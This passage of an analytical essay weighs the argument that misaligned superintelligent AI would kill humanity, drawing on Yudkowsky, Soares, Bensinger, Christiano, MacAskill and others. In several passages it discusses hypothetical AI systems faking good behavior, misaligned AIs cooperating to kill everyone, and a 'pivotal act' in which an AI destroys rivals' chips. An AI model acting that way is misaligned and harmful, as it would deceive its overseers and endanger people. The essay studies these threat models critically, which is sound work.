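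Counting dogs as a success for breeding would lower Laplace's figure to 1/2. Yudkowsky could reasonably refuse to count them, since no breeder has produced an animal that can invent new options for itself. But then neither analogy includes a deliberate attempt to shape the goals of a general intelligence, which is what matters most. Yudkowsky called Christiano's response a solid contribution, but that doesn't settle the point about breeding. A reader of the 2025 book complained that one of its chapters depended on rejecting that point, and that he still didn't know what MIRI's answer was.

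Carlsmith also argues that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. He grants that a mind can have a concept and not be moved by it, but thinks having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants.

Much of this dispute is about how predictable training is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book that a powerful AI's preferences may be so chaotic that training it twice would produce different ones. If so, success with one system is little evidence that the next will succeed. But if the results of training depend on the data and the design in regular ways, researchers can learn those patterns from weaker systems before anything dangerous exists. The experiments with insecure code partly support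 both sides, since the results surprised experts but turned out to be repeatable and reversible.

### Taking the premises away one at a time

The later argument doesn't need the premise that human values are complex. Even if they were simple, an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people would be just as dangerous, and extinction could still follow. Yudkowsky's own analogy supports this, since he calls reproductive fitness a very simple criterion, and natural selection still didn't produce creatures that pursue it. If that history is a good guide, training would fail to instill even simple values. A complete instruction wouldn't help either, so the argument can also do without the premise about wishes.

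The case for doom depends on the claim that intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it. If every sufficiently capable mind came to care about people, everyone would live even if developers were careless about goals. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this claim one of the crucial underpinnings of the book's case, and he arranged to debate it with Soares.

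The argument also requires that AI systems steer toward outcomes and gain by killing people. A reader of Bensinger's essay objected that an AI indifferent to human survival wouldn't necessarily want everyone dead. People run the power stations and chip factories, so it would first need to be confident that it could replace them. This seems right, but it gives an AI a reason to cooperate only until machines can do the work, and an indifferent AI would have a strong incentive to make that happen sooner. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book also considers whether people would remain useful as trading partners.

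Whether the argument needs the fragility of value depends on how far training misses its target. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky counts any survivors as a success, and he expects that someone who could make the death of everyone less than roughly certain could get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. This suggests he doesn't think every near miss is deadly. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Soares say that the worth of a future full of strange minds doesn't seem important for the book's core argument, though it was a main subject of *Value is Fragile* in 2009. Bensinger considers the loss of everything else valuable a more important claim than human extinction, but he built his argument around extinction because more people would immediately see why it mattered.

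The philosopher Will MacAskill brought fragility back into the dispute with a short review, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the critiques of the book. He argued that the evolution analogy gives a reason to expect imperfect alignment, but that an imperfectly aligned AI is very different from one that wants to take over. He also argued that developers can observe an AI in many situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behavior, which natural selection couldn't do with early humans. If he is right that training gets an AI's values close to the intended ones, Yudkowsky and Soares would need something like the 2009 premise to show that close isn't good enough.

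In the supplement, however, they deny that training gets close. They write that training an AI to act a certain way while it is "young" has little bearing on what it will pursue once it matures, and that whatever companies get will be very different from any human goal. This answer is consistent, but it depends on the same analogy MacAskill was questioning.

The title of Hanson's review recalls his complaint that future humans may also have values very unlike those of people today. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that children, unlike an AI, inherit human brains. But they would then be accepting that a mind's origins reveal a good deal about its values, at least in some cases.

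Reviewers disagreed with MIRI most directly about how fast AI would advance. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull ahead by rewriting itself, but the later texts depend less on that mechanism. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a shorter list by Bensinger, begins with the claim that AI able to do science will probably outperform people by a wide margin almost as soon as it exists. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the 2025 book didn't properly argue for a sudden intelligence explosion. She thought its claim that humanity gets only one chance depended on such an explosion, because gradual progress would give people many intermediate systems to learn from. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't require an explosion, because even gradual progress leads to a first critical try.

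Harms is right about that, but Collier's objection is about how much people will know when they get there. Christiano had made a similar complaint in 2022. He thought Yudkowsky often slid from "we must get alignment right on the first critical try" to "we can't learn about alignment from earlier failures". *AGI Ruin* does contain an argument for the second claim. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after the problem of an AI faking good behavior.

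Suppose there are 20 such problems. Ten would then appear only after AIs had begun to fake good behavior. If developers had a 90 percent chance of solving each of those ten in advance, independently of the others, they would solve all ten with a probability of

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

The figure is sensitive to the guess. If only two problems came so late, the probability would be 81 percent. Gradual progress would help by giving developers more time to find the late problems and a better chance of deliberately producing them in weaker systems.

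Christiano expected that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with advanced technology, earlier AIs would either have transformed research or have killed people by more ordinary means. Bensinger doubts that having many earlier AIs would protect anyone. If none of them cared about people, they would have no reason to stop one of them from killing everyone, and they might cooperate to do it. His conclusion can therefore hold without a sudden takeoff by a single AI, provided that the other AIs are misaligned too. He still says that the prospect of rapid gains is possibly the main reason he and his colleagues are more pessimistic than others about how governments will respond.

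Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim about the first try. He writes that practically all of the danger comes from having only one try, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He defends the claim with another that the early essays didn't emphasize, that building only weak, safe AIs wouldn't help. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. He concludes that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all the others, and that any AI strong enough to do that is dangerous. His deliberately exaggerated example is an AI that destroys all the specialized chips other people could use to train one. The argument holds only if governments can't stop the other developers by ordinary means.

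The experiments on human bias matter less than that assumption. Bensinger says the argument rests mostly on the difficulty and novelty of the problem, not on strong claims about society. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can't tell good alignment plans from bad ones, and they compare AI companies to banks. The man who wrote the official American advice to use short, gibberish passwords apologized for it in 2017, but banks still required such passwords in 2025. A bank can survive that mistake, so the comparison doesn't show that a bank would make one that threatened its existence.

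But Bensinger's fifth step is a claim about society, because it predicts that no breakthrough in coordination will come in time. If governments halted the most advanced projects for as long as alignment took, nobody would die even if every other premise were true. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed more restraint than a reader of *AGI Ruin* would expect. Yudkowsky's objection to voluntary restraint still applies, though. When the strongest developers hold back, the weaker ones get more time to catch up, unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere.
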